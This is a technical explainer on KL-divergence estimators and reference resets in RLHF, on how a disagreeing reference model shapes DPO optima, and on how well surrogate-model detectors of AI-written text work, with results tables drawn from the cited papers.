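| Stage | Probability of the answer | KL from current reference | KL from original reference |
|---|---|---|---|
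| 1 | 6.9% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 35.5% | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 80.3% | 0.42 | 3.20 |

The readings can't simply be added up, since their sum is only 0.84 nats, not 3.20. Gao and colleagues assume, as a simplification, that the square root of KL adds up over repeated rounds of RLHF, but that would still give only 2.29 nats here.

Three stages at β = 0.5 lead to the same policy as one stage at β = 0.167, because each stage multiplies the answer's odds by the same factor. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that resets nevertheless performed better in practice than a schedule that keeps the first reference and lowers β to reach the same theoretical optimum. The paper attributes this to the penalty keeping the policy near the region where the reward model had proved reliable in the previous stage. Developers who use resets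 can keep a consistent measure across stages by also logging KL from the original reference.

### Estimator error

The KL values discussed so far have been correct but hard to interpret. Software can also miscalculate KL even when it uses the right reference model. On a training plot, this error can look like a reference mismatch because, in both cases, KL may climb despite the penalty or stay low while behaviour changes.

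No computer can sum over every possible answer, so training software estimates KL from samples. For an answer sampled from policy q, with reference r, the three common estimators are

```
K1 = log(q/r)
K2 = ½ · (log(q/r))²
K3 = log(q/r) + r/q − 1
```

K1 is the log-ratio score. K3 adds a term that averages to zero, so the estimate stays unbiased, and the term also makes it less noisy and prevents negative values. K2 is biased, but only slightly when the two policies are similar.

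To reduce KL, training also needs its gradient, which is how fast KL changes as the policy changes. In the earlier yes/no example, KL is 0.193 nats when the policy answers "yes" 80% of the time and the reference 50%. At that point it rises at a rate of 1.386 as the policy's probability of "yes" rises. If developers add each estimator to the loss and let the software differentiate it, they get:

| Estimator | Average value | Average gradient |
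|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.193 | 0 |
| K2 | 0.172 | 1.386 |
| K3 | 0.193 | 1.875 |
| Truth | 0.193 | 1.386 |

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) explains why the two estimators with the right value have the wrong gradient. Changing the policy changes both the log ratio of each answer and how often the policy gives that answer. Automatic differentiation treats the samples as fixed, so it leaves out the second effect.

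For K1, the remaining part is the average gradient of log q, which is always zero because probabilities sum to one. In the example, the gradient is 1.25 for "yes" and −5 for "no", and 0.8 × 1.25 − 0.2 × 5 = 0. Using K1 in the loss therefore adds noise but no regularisation on average, whatever β is. A developer who sees KL climbing might suspect the reference is wrong or raise β, but neither would help.

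Using K3 in the loss gives the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(reference‖policy). This matters for the safety argument behind the penalty because the reversed divergence can be much smaller. If a policy performs an act half the time that the reference performs one time in a million, KL(policy‖reference) is 6.2 nats, but the reversed divergence is only 0.69. The software may log the first divergence while training penalises the second.

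Developers can get the right gradient by using K2 in the loss or by subtracting K1 from the reward. Subtracting K1 from the reward works because reinforcement learning multiplies the reward by the gradient of log q, which supplies the missing part of the gradient.

Tang and Munos compared using K3 in the loss with using the correct gradient. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics and it stayed close to its reference, the two methods gave similar trade-offs between reward and KL. They then trained an 8B model to imitate a 70B one, starting far from it. The correct gradient steadily reduced KL, while K3 made little progress.

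### Samples from an older policy

Large training runs often update a policy using answers that an earlier version wrote. If the samples in the yes/no example came from an old policy that still matched the reference, K1 would average −0.223 nats, even though a KL divergence can't be negative and the true value is +0.193 nats.

The standard correction weights each sample by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that this weight was missing from the KL term of GRPO, a popular training method that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on an open Chinese model, describes applying the weight to K3. This also corrects the gradient for each token, because the weight contains the current policy's probability,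 which the software also differentiates.

Whole answers are harder to reweight because an answer's weight is the product of its tokens' weights. If the current policy gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1% higher than the old one did, the answer's weight is about 21,000, and a few such answers can dominate the average. Developers therefore tend to use token weights, which leave some bias in the KL of the whole answer.

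### Does the estimator change the trained model?

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared K1 and K3 in both positions, using the initial model as the reference throughout. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with fresh samples from the current policy. K1 in the loss made several runs unstable, and K3 in the reward made training collapse partly or completely. The other two set-ups were stable, and K1 in the reward, the only one with an unbiased gradient, gave better models than K3 in the loss:

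| Model | Relative gain on mathematics | Relative gain on college physics, chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (β = 0.05) | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

The correct gradient helped both models, but only Qwen gained more outside the training domain. Some of the benefit may also come from a difference in regularisation strength, because the same β can regularise more strongly in one set-up than in the other, as in the yes/no example. Shah and colleagues found that lower values of β gave better performance, but they did not test K2.

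They also trained on older samples, where all four set-ups have biased gradients. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both stabilised runs that were unstable without a penalty, and K1 in the reward again produced the better model.

Their recommendation to put K1 in the reward does not apply directly to GRPO. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that GRPO rescales rewards within each group of answers, so a KL penalty added before this rescaling changes the objective. They instead add the penalty afterward and penalize each token for its own log ratio and those of all later tokens. A penalty based only on each token's own log ratio leaves out an early token's effect on everything that follows, even when every sample is fresh.

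## What does preference training learn when the reference disagrees with the preferences?

Many developers skip reinforcement learning and train the policy directly on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The best-known method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), keeps the reference policy but puts it inside the loss, where it changes the target for every pair. When the reference gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one, the loss can fall a long way while the policy still ranks the rejected answer higher.

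### From RLHF to DPO

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method as a way to train on preferences without a separate reward model. The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also sets out, starts from the RLHF optimum, in which each answer's probability is its reference probability times exp(r/β), divided by Z(x). Solving for the reward gives

```
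r(x, y) = β · log(optimum(y|x) / reference(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)
```

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other:

```
reward gap = β · (policy margin − reference margin)
```

The *policy margin* is the policy's log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. The *reference margin* is the same difference under the reference. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers the first answer is σ(reward gap), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). DPO puts the policy in training in place of the optimum and maximises the probability of the choices people made:

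```
loss = −log σ(β · (policy margin − reference margin))
```

An answer's log-ratio score against the reference, multiplied by β, thus acts as its reward and is called the *implicit reward*. The implicit reward ranks a pair correctly whenever the policy margin exceeds the reference margin. If the reference margin is −3, a policy margin of −1 is enough, even though the policy still makes the rejected answer 2.7 times as probable as the preferred one.

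### An optimum that favours the rejected answer

Suppose a user asks the customer-service assistant for another customer's address. People prefer a refusal by a reward gap of 1, which means that 73% of them would choose it. The reference is 20 times as likely to give the address as to refuse, so its margin is −3. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy's margin is

```
−3 + 1/0.5 = −1
```

The optimal policy is still 2.7 times as likely to give the address as to refuse. If these were the only two possible answers, training would raise the refusal rate from 5% to 27%. The reward model and the optimisation are both perfect in this example, so the bad result comes from the reference and from a β too high to overcome it. Refusal becomes the more likely answer only if β is below 1/3.

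### Premature satisfaction

The reference also affects how strongly training updates the policy on each pair. The gradient of the DPO loss contains the weight σ(−β · (policy margin − reference margin)), which shrinks as the policy margin rises relative to the reference margin. With β = 1, a reference margin of −3 and a policy margin of −1, the weight is σ(−2) = 0.119. With a neutral reference margin of 0, it would be σ(1) = 0.731, about six times as large. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this *premature satisfaction*, because the weight shrinks while the policy still ranks the pair wrongly.

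Three versions of the open model Llama-3-8B served as references in a test of how often the reference disagrees with the label on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs. The stronger versions disagreed less often, but even one that had already had preference training disagreed with the label (a negative margin) on about 45% of pairs.

Some of these negative margins reflect answer length rather than a preference for worse answers, because the margins are totals over whole answers. At 1 nat per token, an answer 50 tokens longer than the alternative loses 50 nats, however good it is.

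Trained models still rank many pairs wrongly. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) found that most leading preference-tuned models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in fewer than 60% of pairs. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how this depends on β. They trained a fine-tuned Mistral 7B model on UltraFeedback, with the starting model as the reference, and scored it on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own:

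| β | Pairs the implicit reward ranks correctly | Pairs the policy ranks correctly | AlpacaEval 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 43.5% | 7.57 |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 14.03 |
| 0.05 | 74.4% | 51.3% | 13.29 |
| 0.02 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 16.06 |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 16.25 |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 12.36 |

At β = 0.1, a developer who checked only the implicit reward would think that training had worked on 72% of pairs, but the policy ranked the pairs no better than chance. Lowering β corrected more rankings, as the formula predicts, because the optimum moves each margin by the reward gap divided by β. But of the five trained models, the one with the best rankings had the lowest benchmark score. A policy that correctly ranks the two fixed texts in a pair may still write something worse than either.

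### Do DPO and RLHF have different objectives?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, draw a stronger conclusion from negative margins. Their theorem states that DPO optimises the same objective as RLHF if and only if every pair satisfies

```
reference margin > −(reward gap) / β
```

This is the condition for the optimal RLHF policy to favour the preferred answer. The address example violates it, since −3 is less than −2. They argue that in such cases RLHF settles at its optimum while DPO keeps increasing the policy margin, so the two methods must have different objectives.

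The condition correctly identifies when the RLHF optimum favours the rejected answer, but the proof that the objectives then differ does not hold up. It starts from the RLHF optimum, raises the policy margin on the offending pair, and observes that the DPO loss falls. This counts only the labels that favour the preferred answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which the theorem assumes, 27% of people in the address example would choose the other answer, and their labels push the margin down. Including them changes where the minimum is:

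| Policy margin | Loss if every label favours refusal | Average loss with 73% favouring refusal |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| −2 | 0.474 | 0.609 |
| −1 | 0.313 | 0.582 |
| 0 | 0.201 | 0.605 |
| 1 | 0.127 | 0.665 |

The average loss is lowest at a policy margin of −1, which is also the RLHF optimum. The two match for any pair, because the loss is lowest when the model's predicted preference rate, σ(β · (policy margin − reference margin)), equals the true rate, σ(reward gap). The policy margin is then reference margin + (reward gap / β), whether that is positive or negative.

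The proof also never uses the violated condition. Raising the margin lowers the one-sided loss for every reference, so the same step would show that DPO and RLHF differ even when the condition holds, which would contradict the other half of the theorem. In their appendix, Yang and colleagues accept that the algebra behind DPO works for either sign of the margin. They also accept that RLHF ends up favouring the rejected answer too, which they call RLHF's optimal trade-off.

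The flaw the theorem describes therefore comes from the reference and affects both DPO and RLHF. A developer who finds it in a DPO model and switches to RLHF with the same reference and β should expect the same rankings, if both methods reach their optimum.

The same reasoning applies to premature satisfaction. With β = 1, a reward gap of 2 means that 88% of people prefer the answer, and the optimum then has a margin of −1. At that margin, the upward push of 0.88 × 0.12 cancels the downward push of 0.12 × 0.88. The small weight of 0.119 is premature only if more than 88% of people prefer the answer, or if the developer wants the preferred answer to come first regardless of the reference.

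Yang and colleagues also found that 45.5% of pairs violated the condition with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference and β = 0.1. But the average reward gap divided by β was only 0.20, so the average gap was 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would then choose the preferred answer just 50.5% of the time, so the reward scores are probably not on the scale that the theorem requires. Even with a gap of 1, which would move each margin by 10 nats, many pairs would probably still violate the condition, because the standard deviation of the reference margins was about 47 nats.

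### Finite data and slow gradients

Real preference datasets usually contain one label per pair, in which case the middle column of the table applies. No finite margin then minimises the loss, because increasing the margin always lowers it, whether the reference margin is positive or negative. RLHF has a similar problem, since a sufficiently flexible reward model can keep lowering its loss by widening the reward gap on a pair with only one label.

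With unlimited training on such data, DPO would eventually rank every labelled pair correctly. Training stops long before that, and Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, models when. The gradient with respect to the policy margin has size β · σ(−β · (policy margin − reference margin)). If updates become negligible once this falls below some tolerance τ, training stops when

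```
policy margin − reference margin = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1)
```

In experiments with the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, a tolerance of about 0.0006 fitted best. At β = 0.1, the formula then gives a lead of 51 nats over the reference. A pair with a reference margin of −20 would finish at +31, and one starting at −80 would finish at −29, still wrong only because training stopped. These values are rough because the tolerance depends on the learning rate, the optimiser and the length of training.

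A smaller β does not always move the policy further, because β also multiplies the gradient. Below β = 2τ, the gradient is negligible from the start and the policy barely moves. In Kruzhilov's runs, the final KL divergence from the reference was 0.83 nats per token at β = 0.002 but 0.54 at β = 0.01, and at the smallest β it hardly changed. He proposes a loss that removes this effect and has the same optimum as DPO, so it can speed up training but cannot remove a ranking that the optimum inherits from the reference.

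The policy normally starts as a copy of the reference, so its lead over the reference is zero and every pair has a gradient weight of 0.5. Pairs that the reference misranks start with the same weight as the others, but the policy must change more to rank them correctly. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) argues that a reference that misranks a pair shifts the sigmoid towards its flat region, where gradients are small. The weight is small at the start of training only if the developer uses a reference different from the model the policy starts from.

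Some evidence suggests that incomplete training matters in practice. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* calculated how many pairs a model would rank correctly if it optimised the DPO or RLHF objective perfectly. Existing models fell well short of that number, so the inherited optimum can't explain all of their errors. A direct test would collect many labels for each pair, train until the loss stops falling, and check whether the policy margins match the reference margins plus the scaled reward gaps.

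### Ignoring the reference when it disagrees

Yuan and colleagues propose HyPO, a one-line change to DPO. It replaces the reference margin with max(0, reference margin), so a reference that disagrees with the label counts as neutral. In their example, this raises the gradient weight from 0.119 to 0.731.

The change also moves the optimum. If 88% of people prefer the answer, DPO's best margin is −1 and HyPO's is about +1.9. But clipping does not always put the preferred answer first. If only 60% prefer it, HyPO's best margin is about −0.5, because the reference margin is +3 for the 40% who chose the other answer, and HyPO leaves that unchanged.

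In their cleanest experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained the same Llama-3-8B starting model with DPO and with HyPO, changing only the clipping. The policy ranked 55.9% of held-out pairs correctly with DPO and 60.4% with HyPO. A GPT-4 judge preferred HyPO's answers to DPO's in 55.9% of comparisons.

Their main benchmark results show larger gains, but there HyPO also had a stronger reference and an extra fixed margin of 10 nats that the policy had to exceed. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length. "Base" models had only supervised fine-tuning before preference training, and "Instruct" models are the developers' own released assistants. SimPO removes the reference and TR-DPO updates it during training:

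| Method | Mistral-7B Base | Mistral-7B Instruct | Llama-3-8B Base | Llama-3-8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.6% | 35.1% | 24.3% | 40.9% |
| SimPO | 27.3% | 38.4% | 30.7% | 46.0% |
| TR-DPO | 24.9% | 36.5% | 31.8% | 46.7% |
| HyPO with both additions | 32.8% | 38.9% | 34.7% | 49.5% |

On the two Llama models, full HyPO beat DPO by an average of 8.9 percentage points across adjusted and raw win rates. Without the two additions, its lead was 4.7 points, so clipping accounts for about half of the gain.

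Clipping is harmful when a label is wrong and the reference correctly disagrees with it. DPO's reference margin limits the damage in this case, while HyPO pushes the policy hard towards the wrong answer. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that labels are generally reliable. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4's scores, so a negative reference margin can also mean that GPT-4 was wrong.

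Yang and colleagues instead add a margin to the DPO loss that grows when the reference gives the two answers low probabilities. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.1% to 26.6%. When they first damaged the reference by fine-tuning it on rejected answers, DPO scored 15% to 17% and their method scored 24% to 28%. But training also started from the damaged model, so the experiment does not show how much of DPO's poor result came from the reference. Their method also beat a version of DPO with clipped margins, but that comparison left out ordinary DPO, so it provides little evidence about whether clipping helps.

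### Removing the reference

*SimPO* (2024) removes the reference altogether. Çağatan and Akgün give its reward as

```
reward = (β / answer length) · log policy(answer)
```

SimPO's reward is the policy's average log-likelihood per token, with no reference model. Training pushes the preferred answer's reward above the rejected one's by a target margin. Ranking answers by this average can differ from ranking them by total probability. A 100-token answer at −1.0 nats per token has a higher average than a 50-token answer at −1.1, but a far lower total probability.

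Removing the reference from a loss like DPO's is equivalent to using a reference that gives every answer the same probability, because that reference's margin between any two answers is always zero. Such a reference can't misrank a pair, but it contains no information about acceptable behaviour, so the safety argument for staying close to it no longer applies. Liu and colleagues prove that the simplest reference-free loss, without SimPO's length correction or target margin, corresponds to reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. In their Pythia runs, Çağatan and Akgün found a length-normalised version of that objective less stable than the KL penalty.

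The benchmark evidence for removing the reference is mixed. SimPO beat DPO by 3.3 to 6.4 points in the table above, but in Yang and colleagues' experiments SimPO's length-adjusted score was less than a point higher than DPO's, and its raw win rate was about a point lower. Liu and colleagues tested the simplest reference-free loss on Mistral. It ranked more pairs correctly than DPO with a well-chosen β (69.7% against 60.5%), but it scored lower on AlpacaEval 2 (12.84 against 16.25) and its answers were twice as long. SimPO's length correction is meant to prevent this, so the result is stronger evidence against the simple loss than against SimPO.

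### Updating or replacing the reference

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) describes TR-DPO, which updates the reference during training, either by blending in the policy's parameters or by copying the policy at fixed intervals. In the address example, the first optimum has a margin of −1. If that policy becomes the new reference, the next optimum has a margin of −1 + 2 = +1, and the assistant now favours refusing. TR-DPO beat DPO on all four models in the table, by 1.4 to 7.5 points. As with the reference resets in RLHF, each copy weakens the constraint that keeps the policy close to the original model, including to any good behaviour that the preference data do not cover.

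A developer could instead choose a stronger model as the reference. Liu and colleagues tried this with two starting models, Mistral-7B and Tulu-2-7B, which is based on Llama 2. On AlpacaEval 2, the best scores over several values of β were:

| Starting model | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as reference | Llama-3-70B-Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
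| Tulu-2-7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

Llama-3-70B-Instruct was by far the strongest of these models, with a score of 34.40, but it was the worst reference for Mistral-7B. With the other Mistral model as its reference, Tulu became worse than it had been before DPO. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference must be similar enough to the model being trained, perhaps in architecture or pretraining data. Four pairings are too few to establish this, and Liu and colleagues have no measure that a developer could use to identify compatible references in advance.

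The preference labels may also have contributed little to the best result. That result came at β = 1, where a reward gap of 1 moves the optimal margin only 1 nat from the reference margin, compared with 100 nats at β = 0.01. Training at β = 1 therefore mostly teaches the policy to copy the stronger reference model's margins. After training, Mistral-7B scored 20.25, almost the same as its reference's 20.55.

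Developers can also combine several references. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* combines them with a weighted geometric mean, so the combined margin on a pair is the weighted average of the individual margins. With equal weights, margins of −3 and +1 average to −1, which raises the optimum in the address example from −1 to +1. If both references had a margin of −3, combining them would change nothing. The paper extends its results to DPO but reports no experiments, so it is unclear how often available models disagree in a way that would help.

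## Can a detector recognise AI text with a model that did not write it?

Many detectors of AI text score it with a surrogate model, because the chatbot's token probabilities are private and the user may not know which chatbot to suspect. But the justification for the score usually applies only when the scoring model also wrote the text.

### Why the writer is the ideal scorer

A chatbot writes by drawing tokens from its own predictions, so its text should be likely under them. People choose words for other reasons, and their text tends to be less likely. The simplest detector therefore flags text with a high log-likelihood per token.

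Call minus the log-probability of a token its *surprise*. The *entropy* of a model is the average surprise of its own tokens. When a surrogate r scores text from a writer q, the average per token is

```
average log r = −(entropy of q) − KL(q‖r)
```

The first term would be there even if the writer scored its own text. The second comes from using a surrogate, and it makes AI text look more human. In the earlier colour language, a writer that gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each scores its own text at an average of −0.64 per word. A surrogate that gives each word a probability of 1/3 scores the same text at −1.10. It also gives every text of the same length the same score, so its scores can't distinguish AI text from human text.

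### What the other scores try to cancel

Log-likelihood can fail even with the right model, because the detector doesn't have the prompt. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "capybara problem". If a user asks for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist, the answer will be improbable under any model that isn't given the request. Later scores therefore compare the text's likelihood with the likelihood expected for a text of that kind.

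DetectGPT gets its comparison by having another model replace some of the phrases:

```
log r(text) − average of log r(rewritten versions)
```

The method relies on the idea that a model's own text lies near a local peak of that model's likelihood, so most rewrites lower the likelihood, whereas human text has no such peak. Subtracting the rewrites' likelihood from the original's removes the effects of topic and length, which the rewrites share with the original. When a surrogate model computes the likelihoods, the score also depends on whether the surrogate assigns a higher likelihood to the writer's wording than to the rewriter's. If the surrogate would be likely to generate different wording, its likelihood peaks at that wording instead of at the original text.

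Fast-DetectGPT avoids the slow rewriting step. It keeps the original text and considers alternative tokens at each position:

```
(log r(text) − μ) / σ
```

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability when alternatives replace the actual tokens. If the surrogate also supplies the alternatives, the numerator is the expected surprise minus the actual surprise, which cancels the unpredictability of each position. Dividing by σ puts texts of different lengths on a common scale. The numerator's average per token is

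```
(entropy of r) − (entropy of q) − KL(q‖r)
```

This is zero if r and q are the same, so a model's text would not stand out if software drew it straight from the model's predictions. It does stand out, partly because software often favours the more likely tokens. In the colour language, a program that always picks red has a surprise of 0.22 per word, while the model's predictions imply 0.64, so the numerator is +0.42 per word. With the surrogate that gives each word a probability of 1/3, the numerator is zero.

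Binoculars uses two closely related models, and divides instead of subtracting:

```
score = (average of −log m(actual token)) / (average of −log m(token drawn from b))
```

In the standard version, m is the open model Falcon-7B-Instruct and b is its base model, Falcon-7B. The score's numerator is the log of the text's perplexity. Its denominator is the log *cross-perplexity*, which measures what m's surprise would be if b had chosen each next token. Binoculars classifies text as AI-written if the score is below 0.901. A GPT-4 passage about a capybara had a surprise of 2.20 per token, well above the average for human text, but the denominator was about 3.0. The score was therefore 0.73, and the detector correctly classified the passage as AI-written.

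The writing model q affects the numerator through the tokens it chooses, but the denominator averages over the tokens b would choose. The denominator therefore doesn't cancel any extra surprise from KL(q‖m), which pushes the score for AI text towards the human range.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model*, use the log-ratio score of an instruction-tuned model against its base model:

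```
IRM = sum over tokens of log(instruct(token) / base(token))
```

They derive it from DPO's implicit reward, with an empty prompt. The base model is there to cancel whatever makes the text easy or hard for both models, which should leave the effect of instruction tuning. Averaged over a writer's texts, the score per token is

```
KL(q‖base) − KL(q‖instruct)
```

Neither model needs to have written the text. The average is positive whenever the writer is closer to the instruction-tuned model than to the base model. But a chatbot whose developers tuned it towards a different style may be closer to the base model, and the detector would miss its text. Because IRM is a sum, it grows with the length of the text.

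### How much a different surrogate costs

Han, Xu and Cai (2026), in *When Less is More*, scored the same texts with their writers and with a surrogate. Five open models with 2.7 to 7 billion parameters continued news articles, stories and forum answers. The surrogate was GPT-2-XL, an older and smaller model than any of them. The average AUROCs were:

| Score | Writer as scorer | GPT-2-XL as scorer |
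|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.873 | 0.713 |
| DetectGPT | 0.932 | 0.718 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.988 | 0.852 |

Some of the loss may come from GPT-2-XL being a generally weak model, but a comparison between models of similar size suggests that mismatch matters too. News text written by Falcon-7B was about 0.35 per token more predictable than expected when Falcon-7B scored it, but only 0.13 when GPT-J-6B did. Human-written news text was close to zero on the same measure.

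Much of the damage to detection came from tokens where the surrogate's predictions had low entropy. On the fifth of tokens with the lowest entropy, Falcon's choices were 0.29 more surprising to GPT-J than expected, compared with 0.02 for human text. Those tokens made Falcon's text look more human than human text does. Discarding the half of the tokens where GPT-2-XL's predictions were most concentrated raised the average AUROC for the five writers from 0.853 to 0.933, using Fast-DetectGPT's score without the division by σ. But the same filter lowered the AUROC for GPT-4o's text from 0.877 to 0.840.

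A wrong surrogate can also reverse a detector's ranking. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, scored 2,000 human texts and 2,000 texts by eight open models with five different surrogates. They compared existing scores with their own, called CPD:

| Surrogate | Log-likelihood | Fast-DetectGPT | CPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.80 |
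| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.92 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.87 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rate human text as more machine-like than AI text. Reversing the rule would not solve the problem, because with Falcon-7B as the surrogate, log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.03 on text by GPT-OSS-20B and 0.78 on text by the larger GPT-OSS-120B. A teacher would need to know which of the two models a student had used to tell whether a high score was suspicious.

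### Fitting the surrogate to the writer

If the mismatch causes the errors, making the surrogate more like the writer should reduce them. Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DALD*, tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on 5,000 chatbot outputs, which took less than ten minutes on four graphics cards. They then ran Fast-DetectGPT with the surrogate before and after fitting. For text by GPT-4, the AUROCs were:

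| Type of text | Before fitting | After fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 0.800 | 0.979 |
| News | 0.707 | 0.995 |
| Stories | 0.930 | 0.998 |

The gain from fitting depended on the starting surrogate. On medical answers by Claude 3, fitting raised Llama-3-8B's score from 0.776 to 0.910, but GPT-Neo-2.7B's only from 0.890 to 0.900. The exact size of some gains is uncertain, because the paper gives both 0.942 and 0.994 for the fitted Llama-2-7B on the same kind of text.

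Zeng and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that a fine-tuned surrogate can separate AI text from human text. If the writer's scores for the two kinds of text differ by at least Δ, and the surrogate's score for each text is within Δ/3 of the writer's, then the surrogate's scores still differ by at least Δ/3. The proof assumes that fine-tuning brings the surrogate this close on nearly every text. But fine-tuning on a chatbot's outputs reduces KL(writer‖surrogate), an average over the chatbot's texts. It guarantees little about the surrogate's scores for human texts, which the detector also needs.

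A DALD surrogate fitted only to GPT-4's text also improved at detecting text by Claude 3. Its AUROCs were 0.888 to 0.925 before fitting and 0.988 to 0.999 after. Zeng and colleagues infer that the leading closed models have similar distributions. The surrogate may instead have learned a general chatbot style. DALD would then work partly as a trained style classifier and wouldn't need to match the writing model closely. Fitting another copy of the surrogate to human answers to the same prompts would help show how much of the gain comes from learning the format of an answer.

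### Human text that looks generated

A surrogate can also misjudge human text. Famous passages appear many times in training data, and models often predict them almost word for word. Hans and colleagues ran Binoculars on 11 well-known human texts, and it classified three of them as AI-written:

| Text | Surprise per token | Cross-perplexity (log) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
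| "I have a dream" speech | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| Passage from *Cosmos* | 2.39 | 2.83 | 0.85 |
| "Blowin' in the Wind" | 1.12 | 1.22 | 0.92 |
| An unreleased Bob Dylan song | 3.30 | 3.27 | 1.01 |

The denominator is meant to correct for predictable text, but it can't fully correct for memorisation. Suppose both models give the next word a probability of 95% and spread the other 5% evenly over 100 words. The likely word has a surprise of 0.05, but the denominator is 0.43 because it includes the rare cases where another word appears. On ordinary text, those cases occur about one time in 20 if the models are well calibrated, so the average score is near 1. On a memorised passage they never occur, so the score is 0.12.

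Hans and colleagues point out that flagging a memorised text may be acceptable in a search for plagiarism, but not when someone is trying to remove AI text from a training corpus. Tests of whether a text was in a model's training data deliberately look for much the same signal.

Simple or conventional prose can cause false positives even if no model has memorised it. Hans and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which commercial detectors flagged 48% to 76% of English essays by non-native speakers. Binoculars did much better on a similar collection, with 99.67% accuracy on both the original essays and versions with corrected grammar. This suggests the normaliser removes some of the differences in predictability between human writers, even though it fails on the Constitution.

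### Languages the surrogate predicts poorly

When the surrogate was trained on little text in a language, KL(q‖r) is large and the surrogate assigns AI text in that language low probability. In tests on Urdu, Russian, Bulgarian and Arabic, Binoculars missed much of ChatGPT's text, although Hans and colleagues report that false positives stayed rare. They suggest that a pair of stronger multilingual models would catch more.

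False positives don't always stay rare. Tang and colleagues set a threshold for CPD that was meant to flag 5% of human texts in English, then applied it to another collection in eight languages, always with Falcon-7B as the surrogate:

| Language | AUROC | Human text flagged | AI text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.94 | 8.0% | 79.1% |
| English | 0.92 | 7.0% | 70.4% |
| Spanish | 0.89 | 11.8% | 70.1% |
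| Chinese | 0.85 | 4.6% | 43.9% |
| Russian | 0.68 | 7.2% | 21.0% |
| Arabic | 0.65 | 11.3% | 22.6% |

In Arabic, the detector flagged twice as much human text as intended and still missed more than three quarters of the AI text. In Spanish, its AUROC was good but its false positive rate was the highest of all eight languages, so a detector can rank texts well in a new language and still need a new threshold.

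Nguyen and Akilesh (2025) say in *VietBinoculars* that Falcon was trained mainly on English and French. They replaced the detector's two Falcon models with PhoGPT-4B, a model built for Vietnamese, and its chat version, and report over 99% accuracy on Vietnamese news and literature. They also chose new thresholds using Vietnamese texts, so the accuracy figure doesn't show how much the new models contributed.

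### When a surrogate transfers

Binoculars shows that a detector can work well without the writer. Hans and colleagues compared Falcon and Llama models on text by ChatGPT. These are the shares of AI text they detected at a false positive rate of 0.01%:

| Type of text | Falcon, perplexity only | Llama, perplexity only | Falcon pair, Binoculars | Llama pair, Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 86% | 86% | 93% | 95% |
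| News | 65% | 67% | 95% | 99% |
| Student essays | 78% | 42% | 98% | 99% |

On essays, the choice of surrogate model strongly affected detection by perplexity alone but barely affected Binoculars. The normaliser in Binoculars seems to have cancelled most of the differences between surrogates.

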